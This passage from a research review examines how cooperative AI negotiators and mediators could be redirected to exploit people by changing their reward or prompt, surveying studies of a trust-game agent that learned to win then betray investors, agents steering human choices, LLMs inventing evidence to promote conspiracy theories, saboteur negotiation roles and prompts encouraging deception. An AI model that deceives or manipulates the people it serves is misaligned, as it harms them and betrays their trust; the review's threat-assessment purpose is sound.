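The more serious weakness is that δ is the worst error over every situation and every action. A cooperative planner's records may show that it predicts very well in the situations it usually meets, but they can't show that δ is small. If the planner has never made a threat, its records place no limit on how wrong it is about threats. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error over the data and adds a penalty for how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that collected them. Similarly, *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the model needs to be accurate in the situations the evaluated policy leads to. A reward swap changes those situations but not the model, so the same model can be very accurate for a mediator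 and poor for an adversary.

Suppose the ten-unit planner has only ever offered 5 and 4, and knows exactly how often people accept each. It has to guess how often they would accept 3 and 2. The table below compares two possible guesses with the true acceptance rates. The first uses the predictions from the original example, and the second extends a straight line through the rates for the two observed offers.

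| Units offered | Observed | First guess | Straight-line guess | True chance | True score at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **1.80** |
| 3 | No | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 2 | No | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With the first guess, the strictly competitive planner makes the mistake described earlier, offering 3 when 4 would have been better. With the straight line, it offers 2, predicts 4.8 and gets only 0.6. The cooperative planner offers 5 either way, so its performance wouldn't reveal which guess it was using. Search makes the problem worse because it looks for the plan with the highest predicted score, which can be high either because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it.

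Under the first guess, a self-interested planner (λ = 0) offers 4, which is in fact its best offer and lies within the old data. Under the straight-line guess, it would offer 2, expecting 6.4 but getting 0.8. Even a modest redirection can therefore fail if the model's predictions are too optimistic for offers outside its data.

An attacker can fix this particular gap with little effort. If the strictly competitive planner were limited to offers that appear in the records, it would choose 4. Alternatively, the attacker could test the offer of 3. About 25 trials would estimate its chance of acceptance to within roughly 10 percentage points, and each trial would yield an average of 0.2 less than offering 4. Someone running thousands of small negotiations could easily absorb that loss, but someone planning a single large betrayal couldn't rehearse it on the real target.

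### Small errors that add up

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of planning against learned models of other agents. In its game, a donor gives something up to provide a larger benefit to a recipient, who then rates the donor. Other agents see the ratings and may later treat the donor differently. The learning agent watches the others, trains small networks to predict their donations and ratings, and improves its own policy in simulated games against those networks. Its goal is its own payoff throughout, so the study doesn't involve a change of objective.

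In one of the harder settings, both other agents followed a strict rule that penalises helping someone with a bad reputation. The learner's own play was mostly cooperative, so its models had little data about anything else. It learned to treat good and bad partners differently in only 1 of 3 runs. The team then had it play 100 games at random before training, kept its models fixed afterwards, added more random variation to its actions and trained it for longer. With these changes, it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. A smaller amount of random variation on its own hadn't helped in any of 3 runs, which suggests that the initial random play was important, though the team changed too much at once to be sure.

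The models were then very accurate by ordinary standards. On a grid of test inputs, their average error was close to zero and their largest error was 0.012, for actions and ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. But the payoff per interaction was about 1.0 higher in simulated games than in the real game, where successful runs averaged 3.06.

The gap was present before the agent changed its policy, and it didn't grow during training. This suggests that the gap didn't come from the policy learning to exploit small errors in its models of the other agents, although planners can exploit such errors, as the straight-line guess shows. Lin and colleagues suggest that slight overestimates built up over about 50 interactions, with each wrong rating affecting later behaviour. But they place those overestimates in the region where the trained policy ends up, which doesn't easily explain a gap that appeared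 before training.

The inflated predictions did little harm to the policy. Successful runs earned 94% of what the agent earned when it had access to the others' true decision rules. A model that overrates every plan by a similar amount can still rank them correctly, so a model that would badly mislead someone forecasting profits may be good enough for an attacker who only needs a good plan. The experiment didn't include the harder test of a new objective that leads to plans whose errors differ from one another.

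### Counterparts who notice

The other agents in that experiment followed fixed rules. A person who realises that a mediator has turned against them can refuse offers they used to accept, lie about their preferences or leave. The model may have been accurate about how that person treats a friendly mediator, but their behaviour depended partly on believing the mediator was friendly.

Suppose a share *q* of people notice the change in the ten-unit game and refuse anything below 5. A self-interested planner earns 4.75 by offering 5 and 5.4 × (1 − *q*) by offering 4, so the lower offer is better only if *q* is below about 12%. A strictly competitive planner, which aims only to do better than the other person, is harder to deter with refusals because it scores 0 when someone refuses, the same as when it splits the units equally.

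Game theorists have studied a more precise version of this problem in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, but it misses chances to profit from a weak one. A best response to a model of the opponent takes advantage of the modelled weaknesses, but other opponents may be able to exploit it. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) notes that even the modelled opponent may be able to exploit it if the model is inaccurate. Researchers measure a strategy's exploitability by how much an ideal opponent could win against it beyond the normal value of the game.

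Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2007, the restricted Nash response. The player prepares for an opponent who follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays as well as possible against the player's strategy. At *p* = 0 the player ignores the model and plays an equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 the player trusts the model completely. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes an equivalent formulation, in which the player chooses the best response to the model from among strategies whose possible loss stays within a limit. Ganzfried and Sandholm developed a related approach for repeated games in 2015, in which the player has an allowance for risk and decides how to use it based on an opponent model and the history of the match.

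The compromise can be very favourable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested restricted responses in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker. Against one opponent who made small mistakes in many places, *p* = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of the best response's exploitability. The trade-off varied considerably between opponents. Trusting an incomplete model was also risky. A method that immediately played a best response to the little it had learned ended up losing 0.66 chips per hand against one opponent, even though that opponent never adapted.

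Li and Huang's method checks each new strategy against an ideal opponent before using it and rejects any that could lose more than a chosen budget. This check doesn't use the opponent model, so a mistaken model can reduce the profit but can't push expected losses past the budget. Across 24 scripted opponents in Leduc, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a more cautious one that waited for proof of profit before exploiting anyone. A simpler mixture of equilibrium play and best response, using the same observations, went over the budget by a factor of 13.6. In a larger game, short matches often provided too little evidence for the method to exploit anyone.

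A redirected negotiator would struggle to use this protection. The check has to consider everything an opponent could do, which is possible in a tiny poker game but not in an open-ended conversation. Most negotiations also aren't zero-sum, since both sides usually lose if talks collapse, and equilibrium strategies don't offer the same guarantee outside zero-sum games. *Safe Equilibrium* proposes an extension to other kinds of games and more than two players, but the extension still needs a model of how each player behaves. Without such a check, an attacker has to rely on people not noticing, or on dealing with each of them only once.

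### When reuse should be cheap

These results suggest that redirection should be easiest when the counterpart model predicts people's responses, or at least keeps each party's payoff separate, and when the new plans resemble deals already in its data. Short negotiations and counterparts who don't share information with each other also help the attacker. A haggling assistant that settles the price of used furniture with thousands of strangers comes close to meeting these conditions. It has records of people accepting and rejecting a wide range of prices, it can test unusual offers with little risk, and few sellers will deal with it twice. A mediator in a long-running labour dispute is a much worse candidate, because both sides know it well, a hostile strategy would be very unlike anything in its records, and a single failed attempt could end their trust in it.

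A self-interested objective is usually easier to reach than a strictly competitive one because it tends to require smaller changes in behaviour, and it is enough for many harmful uses.

Language models may have fewer gaps than planners trained only on their own deals. Their training text includes hard bargaining, threats and fraud, along with people's responses to them, so a model that has been used only as a mediator may still predict fairly well how people react to an adversary. None of the theorems can be used to estimate how well, because they all require a measure of the model's error on the new plans, and the records of a cooperative system don't contain one.

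## Experiments that keep the counterpart model and change the reward

One way to find out how wrong a counterpart model is about new plans is to try those plans on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020). They trained a neural network to predict how people play a simple game, then froze it and used it to train two agents, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make both players' earnings equal. Both agents then played against new people.

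### One model of investors, two rewards

The game has ten rounds and two players, an investor and a trustee. In each round the investor receives 20 units and decides how many to send to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much of the tripled amount to return, if any. For example, if the investor sends 10, the trustee gets 30, and returning a third of that leaves each player with 20. The two players together earn 20 units plus twice the investment, so both do well if the investor sends a lot and the trustee returns enough.

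People played the investor and a computer played the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a trustee that chose among these percentages at random. Investors generally sent more after a round in which the trustee had returned a larger share. The team then trained a recurrent network to predict each person's next investment from the earlier rounds. The network for this game had only three units, according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

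With the network's weights frozen, the team used reinforcement learning to train each agent in simulated games against it. The agent called MAX received, in each round, a reward of

3 × investment − repayment,

which is what the trustee keeps. The agent called FAIR received nothing until the last round, when its reward was

−| trustee's total earnings − investor's total earnings |.

Both agents practised against the counterpart network rather than real people. When they later played with people, the network tracked each investor's moves, and the agent used the network's internal state to choose the next repayment.

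MAX played 209 people and FAIR played 155. MAX earned significantly more than the random trustee or FAIR, and FAIR ended with a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the random trustee or MAX did. Both agents did slightly worse with people than with the network. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of people they recruited may partly explain this.

MAX began with high repayments, cut them sharply later and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, MAX returned as much as 75% to encourage them. To see why this pays, suppose an investor sends 4 units and gets 9 back. The trustee keeps only 3, but if the investor then sends 16 and gets nothing back, the trustee keeps 48. MAX learned to win people's trust and then betray it through reinforcement learning, using the reward formula and the network's predictions, without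 being programmed to do so.

FAIR also made large repayments in early rounds when investments were low, but for a different reason. If the investor sends fewer than 5 units, they keep more than 15 and the trustee gets less than 15, so the round is unequal even if the trustee returns nothing. FAIR had to encourage larger investments before it could balance the earnings. An investor would therefore have learned little from a generous opening about which agent they were facing.

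The two rewards are not opposite ends of the λ scale. MAX is self-interested, with λ at 0, but FAIR is not fully cooperative. A fully cooperative trustee would care only about the size of the investment, since repayments just move money between the players. FAIR could in principle have met its goal by getting the investor to send 5 units each round and returning nothing, which gives each player 15, even though each would get 30 if the investor sent all 20 and the trustee returned half. The experiment shows that one model of people can serve both a fair agent and an exploitative one, but it doesn't include an agent that maximises the joint benefit or one that tries to make the investor lose.

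### How much the agents depended on the right model

Dezfouli and colleagues ran another experiment in which people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen, either of which might give a small reward. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would give one. Its goal was to make people choose a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could influence people only through their timing.

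The team trained this agent against a network fitted to existing data from 484 people. The agent then led 157 new participants to choose the target 70% of the time; an even split would have been 50%. It tended to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

The team also trained an agent to influence a Q-learner, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. In simulations they then swapped the agents' targets:

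| Agent trained against | Choice of target by model of people | Choice of target by model of Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Against a kind of learner it had not trained with, the agent trained on the model of people lost about 80% of its margin above 50%, and the other agent lost about 66%. Both agents had the same goal and the same type of training, so much of their success seems to have come from preparing for the right counterpart. An accurate model of people is therefore valuable to an attacker, since a policy built for another kind of learner would be a poor substitute. However, these mismatched tests were simulations, and the agents were not retrained for them.

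An attacker may not always need to track individuals. In a test of attention, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. An agent that never saw anyone's responses ordered the symbols to cause mistakes. It was trained against a network fitted to 770 people, and 139 new participants averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is modest, but the agent could change only the order.

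### Language models as the other party

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, repeated the trust game and the two-option choice task with language models in place of people. They fitted a new predictive network to each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, then trained new agents against it. In the choice task, the agents raised the share of choices that went to the target option from 30% to 68% for GPT-3.5, 38% to 94% for Gemini-1.5, 57% to 93% for GPT-4 and 62% to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. All the models except GPT-3.5 tended to settle on one option early and stay with it even when it stopped being rewarded, which made them easy to predict, and easy to control once an agent had established a preference for the target.

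The trust game gave almost the opposite result. MAX earned 273 units from people and 377 from GPT-3.5, which kept investing heavily despite low repayments. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they finished ahead of MAX. Gemini-1.5 also finished slightly ahead, with 224 units to MAX's 205. An investor who sends nothing ends the game with 200, so Gemini-1.5 gained a little by investing. MAX's reward was its own earnings, not its lead over the investor, so finishing behind doesn't mean it failed at its task.

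GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were also cautious with FAIR, investing less and less, so both sides earned little. Distrusting every mediator makes a party hard to exploit but also hard to help. All four models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. They suggest that a model can be very easy to steer in one task and hard to exploit in another, so it is risky to judge a counterpart's vulnerability from a single game.

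### Using a similar model to detect steering

Small predictive models may also help people detect this kind of influence. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper listed by the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with four hidden units to behaviour in a choice task and an attention task like those above. They looked for fixed points, the states where the model settles if the same event keeps happening.

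In the choice task, adversarial rewards moved the fixed point for repeated choices without reward from −0.24 to 1.11. If these values are log-odds, the probability of the choice rose from about 44% to about 75%. The rewards seem to have stopped people from being discouraged when a choice earned nothing. George and colleagues propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's behaviour and flag anyone whose fixed point has moved outside the normal range.

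An auditor would need baseline records from people whom nobody was steering, and a change in someone's behaviour might also have an innocent cause. The same analysis could help an attacker, because people's fixed points before the manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be (correlation −0.60). The 36% of participants who resisted had been close to indifferent between the options at the start. Someone with a mediator's records might be able to pick out the most promising targets before changing the mediator's behaviour.

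### Records of people working together

Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game is an easier test than redirecting a real mediator because their network was trained on neutral data. The random trustee often returned nothing, so the data included people's reactions to that. Records from a fair trustee would contain far fewer examples of the kind of betrayal that MAX later planned. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an agent can push the network into situations missing from its data, where the network will predict people's behavior poorly. They used small networks to limit this problem, but they didn't test the agents with a network trained only on cooperative play.

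The Overcooked experiments used data from people who were trying to cooperate. Carroll and colleagues found that training with their imitation model helped, even though it predicted the real participants much less accurately than it predicted the simulated stand-ins. An inexact model hurt explicit search more, because the players could get stuck. To keep the search manageable, the team had to assume that the human would always do the same thing in the same situation, which probably made the problem worse.

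This suggests that a policy trained by reinforcement learning may tolerate errors that would cause a planner relying on exact predictions to fail. If so, a rough model built for cooperation might still be useful to an attacker willing to train a new policy. But Carroll and colleagues kept the shared reward throughout, and a hostile reward would lead to situations that the imitation model's training data did not cover.

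In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to change what their human partner does in the game Overcooked. The agents learned from existing records of people playing together, without any new interaction. To give an agent a new task, the researchers replaced the rewards in the records with those the new task would have given. One task doubled the reward when the human delivered the soup, and another doubled it for soups made only of tomatoes. People playing for the ordinary reward had no reason to prefer delivering the soup themselves or using only tomatoes, so the agent had to influence them.

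The records didn't need to contain a successful example of influence. For example, a player in one game might put a plate on a counter by mistake, and a player in another game might notice a nearby plate and use it to serve the soup. An agent can combine these events and learn that leaving a plate beside its partner may get them to serve. The training method also lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records, which discourages the agent from relying on plans it has no data on.

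Hong and colleagues also extended the method to estimate the partner's current strategy. In their example, an agent repeatedly blocks a person's way to the onions until the person switches to tomatoes. The agent can then stop blocking, because the person will keep avoiding onions. They report that agents trained with these methods steered people towards better performance on new tasks and could influence people's underlying strategies.

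Blocking someone's path is a slightly coercive way to earn a shared reward, and a similar tactic could plausibly serve a selfish one, though Hong and colleagues didn't test that. Their results suggest that removing examples of manipulation isn't enough to make a dataset safe, because an agent may be able to assemble a tactic from ordinary behaviour. The agent would still need records of how people react to the relevant actions. Normal games include plates on counters, but a mediator's records may contain nothing like a broken promise for the agent to learn from.

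These experiments changed the reward by rescoring old events, which an attacker can do only if the records show what the new reward depends on. Records of Overcooked games show which ingredients went into a soup and who delivered it, whereas records of a negotiation might show the agreed price but not how much the seller lost by accepting it.

### Changing the sign or size of a weight

Two papers from 2026 come closer to changing λ itself. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed an agent that learns a cooperative policy and a hostile one using the same opponent model. The opponent model predicts how the other player will respond to each action the agent might take. The agent then scores the action in two ways:

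cooperative score = own value + α × other player's estimated value

hostile score = own value − α × other player's estimated value

Here α is a positive number, and developers can set it differently for each score. The agent can't see the other player's rewards, so it estimates them by applying its own value function with the players' roles reversed. This works only if both players have the same choices and rank outcomes similarly. A buyer and a seller may not meet that condition, because they have different goals and can take different actions.

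The agent cooperates until its partner's behaviour has reduced its reward by more than a set amount. It then follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps before returning to cooperation. Morri and colleagues tested it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if neither defects. Two players could together earn at most 6 per round. A purely cooperative version earned 0.7 against a partner trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, while the partner earned 3.7. When the agent could switch policies, it got the same kind of partner to cooperate, and together they earned 5.99. Two partners of that kind playing each other earned only 2.

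Switching helped less in a more complicated game where players pick apples, clean a river and can "zap" each other out of play. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, while the cooperative version attempted about 31,000 with the same kind of partner, but both numbers varied greatly across five runs. The average joint reward was 16 with switching and 18 without it, and this difference was well within the variation between runs.

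The hostile policy was meant to punish defection and restore cooperation. Morri and colleagues didn't measure how much the agent could gain by staying hostile towards a cooperative partner. Because the developers already trained a hostile policy and included it in the cooperative agent, anyone able to change the switching rule could make that policy permanent without training anything. A mediator that learned to punish people who break agreements might have the same weakness.

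Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, changed the size of the weight on the other player's payoff. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In these experiments that mostly means maximising expected payoff, with an added incentive to learn about the partner. Their agents score an action as

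(1 − *e*) × own payoff + *e* × other's payoff,

where *e* is the agent's level of empathy. Dividing *e* by 1 − *e* gives λ, so an empathy level of 0.5 is the fully cooperative λ of 1. At the level of 0.6 that they used for their main comparison, the agent cares 1.5 times as much about its partner's payoff as about its own.

Pairs of agents with *e* at 0 almost never cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they could learn about each other. Pairs with the same ability to learn but *e* at 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The paper concludes that predicting a partner and caring about the partner's payoff are separate. The results support this, but the comparison changes *e* for both players at once, so each empathic agent also had an empathic partner.

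Holding the partner fixed gives a better test of a reward swap. With the partner's empathy weight at 0.7, raising the other agent's from 0.2 to 0.4 increased mutual cooperation from 2.2% to 52.8%. Learning about the partner added at most 5.8 percentage points at any level. The exact point where behaviour changes is uncertain, because cooperation was about 49% at 0.2 in another experiment in the paper with apparently similar settings. But in both experiments, a modest change in the empathy weight had a large effect on behaviour.

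Setting *e* to 0.6 also made an agent easy to exploit. When its partner had no concern for it, the empathic agent kept cooperating and earned 4.99 less than the partner in each round, where the largest possible gap was 5. The agent could predict that the partner would defect, but its fixed weight still led it to favour cooperation.

Albarracin and colleagues also tried negative weights. Agents that valued their partner's loss defected together in 100% of rounds, compared with 99.9% for purely self-interested ones. This is poor evidence that spite is harmless, because defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is both the best choice for a selfish player and the most harmful to the partner, so a spiteful agent has no reason to act differently from a selfish one. A game that lets players give up some of their own reward to reduce their partner's would be a much better test.

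The agents also learn about each partner from scratch during play. The selfish and empathic agents use the same method to build a counterpart model, but the resulting beliefs depend on the game. Dezfouli and colleagues' frozen network is stronger evidence that predictions learned before a change of objective remain useful after it. Their study is also the only one of these reward comparisons that measures exploitation of real people.

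### Whether the search carried over

The studies that compare objectives differ in what they keep and in how their agents find new plans.

| Study | What stays the same | What changes | Where the new plans come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Frozen network that predicts people | Goal of earning the most or of equal earnings | A new policy trained for each goal |
| Hong and colleagues | Records of people playing together | Which soups or deliveries earn a bonus | A new policy trained on the rescored records |
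| Morri and colleagues | Opponent model that keeps learning | Sign of the other player's value | A separate policy trained for each sign |
| Albarracin and colleagues | Method of predicting the partner | Weight on the partner's payoff | A comparison of every possible plan |

In Albarracin and colleagues' experiments, the search still works when the reward changes. An agent with two actions that looks three rounds ahead has only eight plans to consider, so the program can score all of them under any weight, but a real negotiation has far too many plans for a program to check each one. Looking further ahead made the agents follow the logic of their predictions more closely. At an empathy level of 0.3, looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised cooperation from 47% to 95% against a partner that copied the agent's last move. It made little difference with partners that barely reacted to the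 agent. The same search could therefore support cooperation or defection, depending on how the agent expected its partner to respond.

The other three teams reused a training algorithm, which can search for a good policy under almost any reward, rather than the planning skill inside a trained cooperative policy. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't start from FAIR when they trained MAX, so their results can't show whether anything FAIR had learned would have helped MAX. Some of it may have, since both agents learned to encourage investors with generous early repayments, but FAIR's tendency to balance the final earnings would have been a handicap.

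One could find out by continuing to train FAIR with MAX's reward and comparing its progress with that of a new agent trained against the same network. The answer would make little practical difference for a game this small. MAX was a small network that trained for at most a million steps in simulation, and switching goals required no new data from people, so an attacker with the counterpart model could train a new agent from scratch. Reusing the search would matter much more for language-model negotiators, which are far more expensive to train and have to find good plans among an enormous number of possible messages.

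## Experiments that change only the instructions

A new prompt may be enough to redirect a language model without retraining. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this for persuasion in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four studies with 3,996 American adults, they instructed language models to either raise or lower a person's belief in a conspiracy theory. The two prompts differed only in direction, so the comparison is about as close as prompting can get to flipping the sign of an objective.

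### Arguing for and against the same belief

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the team kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. The model received the participant's description of the theory as its opening message, and the two then talked, typically for five to ten minutes. In three of the four studies, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence.

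The table below shows the average change in belief, in points. The last column gives the share of conversations in which a model instructed to promote the theory tried to do so.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Tried to promote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% |
| GPT-4o, true claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% |
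| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards did not significantly change how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories. The research organisation FAR.AI had fine-tuned one version to refuse almost nothing, but the standard version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. The fine-tuned version raised belief by an estimated 1.7 points more, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.9. OpenAI's training had not made GPT-4o refuse this task, so an attacker would have gained little by fine-tuning it.

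With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o shifted belief by about the same amount on average whether it argued for or against a theory. But 16% of participants shifted by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The model seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, and a smaller number that they should largely abandon one.

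The difference was much greater when Costello and colleagues asked people what they would say in public. Before and after talking to one of the newer models, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When the model argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither change was quite statistically significant. Even among conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on posts as arguing for it.

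Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims that could damage their reputation. This is somewhat reassuring, because many harmful uses of persuasion require the target to act, and changing their private beliefs may not be enough. But signing a bad contract or revealing a reservation price doesn't involve the same public embarrassment, so a redirected negotiator might not face this obstacle.

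Participants had little reason to suspect the model that was misleading them. In the study without safeguards, they rated the arguments for the theory at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against it at 3.84, and they found the model that promoted the theory more collaborative. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they already found somewhat plausible, so the other model had to disagree with them. Afterwards, a new copy of GPT-4o told participants which claims had been false and explained why. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction reversed the damage, at least immediately, but the new copy had the full transcript and the misleading model's instructions, which the target of a real attack would be unlikely to have.

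### Limits from truthfulness and refusal

Costello and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard: they withdrew GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, the share of its claims that an automated fact-checker rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguing against theories remained about as effective as before. The team didn't preregister this study, but they kept the previous study's design and changed only the prompt.

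In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't try to promote the theory, and often argued against it once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the safeguard's effect largely to these cases, but judging by their figures, the split seems more even. In the other conversations, belief rose by about 7.8 points on average, so weaker arguments account for a little over half of the drop from 11.9.

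The safeguard didn't stop the model from misleading people with true statements. The model could emphasise suspicious facts, leave out context or put true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion, and checking each statement for accuracy wouldn't catch this. A negotiator could do the same by truthfully telling a buyer that someone else made a higher offer last week, without mentioning that the offer was later withdrawn.

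GPT-5.2 was much harder to redirect. Although the prompt allowed it to invent evidence, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and openly refused in 15.6%. As a result, participants who were supposed to become more convinced ended up 14.0 points less convinced. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini when those models promoted theories. Claude still raised belief more than Grok or Gemini did, which is further evidence that a model can persuade people without lying constantly.

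A truthfulness instruction and trained restraint protect against different attackers. The instruction works when the developer controls the prompt and the attacker can only send messages to the system, but an attacker who writes the whole prompt can leave it out. GPT-5.2's restraint came from its training, so it persisted even though the prompt asked for lies. It would offer less protection against an attacker who could fine-tune the model, since fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

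Even without fine-tuning, this kind of refusal may cover only some forms of redirection. GPT-5.2 could recognise most of the theories as false, and arguing for a well-known falsehood is an obvious misuse. By contrast, a request to get a seller to accept a low price looks like ordinary business, and fact-checking can't determine what price the seller should accept. Newer models have been released since these studies, so the results are better evidence that a capable model can resist such instructions than that any particular developer's current model will.

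### Greedy and hostile roles in a negotiation

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had language models play the six parties in a negotiation. In their main game, one party proposes a construction project and another funds it. The others include an environmental group and a labour union. The parties have to settle five issues, which allow 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for each deal, up to 100, and a minimum score it will accept. In the ordinary version, the final deal must be acceptable to at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. Only 55 of the possible deals meet this condition.

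Abdelnabi and colleagues describe each role with a version of the objective-weight formula that covers several counterparts:

score of a deal = *w*₀ × own score + sum of (*w*ⱼ × estimated score of party *j*).

A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's. A greedy agent gives its own score much more weight but still aims for an agreement. A saboteur prefers no agreement and gives its chosen victim's score a negative weight. The models' prompts described each role in ordinary language, for example by telling compromising agents to accommodate others and saboteurs not to care about fairness. The prompts didn't include the weights or suggest particular deals.

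GPT-4 behaved much as the formula would predict. When it played the environmental group as a greedy agent, it proposed deals that were better for itself than when it was compromising, but still fairly good for the parties as a whole. As a saboteur, it proposed deals that were good for itself and bad for the parties as a whole. The victim's score was lower when the prompt named a victim than when the saboteur chose one.

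GPT-4 is now very old. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, which are not recent either. The table shows how often the group reached an acceptable final deal.

| Roles | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone compromising | 81% | 55% | 85% |
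| Environmental group greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Proposer greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two parties greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| Everyone greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur chooses a victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur has a named victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

Every greedy or hostile role reduced the group's success in the original experiment, but in the replication the group often did better with a greedy party or a saboteur than when everyone was compromising. The replication ran only 20 games per condition, so each game accounts for 5 percentage points and some of the differences could easily be due to chance. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that one party's stubbornness may have led the others to make concessions sooner. They also found a bug in the original code that could count an earlier proposal as the final one when the proposer failed to make a valid final offer, which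 would have inflated some success rates.

The effects on individual parties were more robust. Greedy agents still got higher scores for themselves, and a saboteur's named victim still got a lower score than when the saboteur chose its own victim. The group's success rate is therefore a poor measure of redirection. A mediator that secretly favoured one side could produce more agreements than an honest one, so an organisation that monitored only the number of agreements would miss the change.

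The proposer had the most power and did the most consistent damage. All three models reached fewer agreements when the proposer was greedy, because it could veto deals and made the final offer. A mediator often has similar control over which proposals the parties consider. Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that saboteurs did better when they shared interests with the proposer and the funder and could form an alliance with them. When a saboteur had to pick its own victim, its proposals often so clearly opposed the majority that the other agents ignored them.

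### Instructions that win more games

A short instruction can also help an agent that is already competing. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player game of conquest based on *Risk*. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two regions and can see only nearby parts of the map. Players can negotiate in private, share information, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but they don't have to keep their promises. Since only one player can win, every alliance is temporary.

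Agents still need cooperation. Language-model agents won 22.2% of 162 games under the ordinary prompt, but only 12.3% when they couldn't negotiate. O'Neill and colleagues also compared them with people who played from 82 of the same starting positions. The people won 41.5% of their games and the agents 22.0%. People made more counteroffers and rarely promised to send troops to an opponent, whereas the agents agreed to almost everything.

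The team used these differences to write three additions to the agents' prompt, each only one to three sentences long:

| Added instruction | Win rate | Main change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% | Accepted 51.5% of deals without a counteroffer, down from 68.5% |
| Seek support | 30.9% | Obtained 0.56 promises of troops per deal, up from 0.29 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Deceived in 83.0% of negotiations, up from 21.1% |

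These percentages correspond to 36 wins without an added instruction and 50, 50 and 53 with one. Each increase is significant on its own (p = 0.024, 0.041 and 0.017), but a strict correction for three comparisons would leave none clearly significant. The increases in wins are much less certain than the changes in behaviour.

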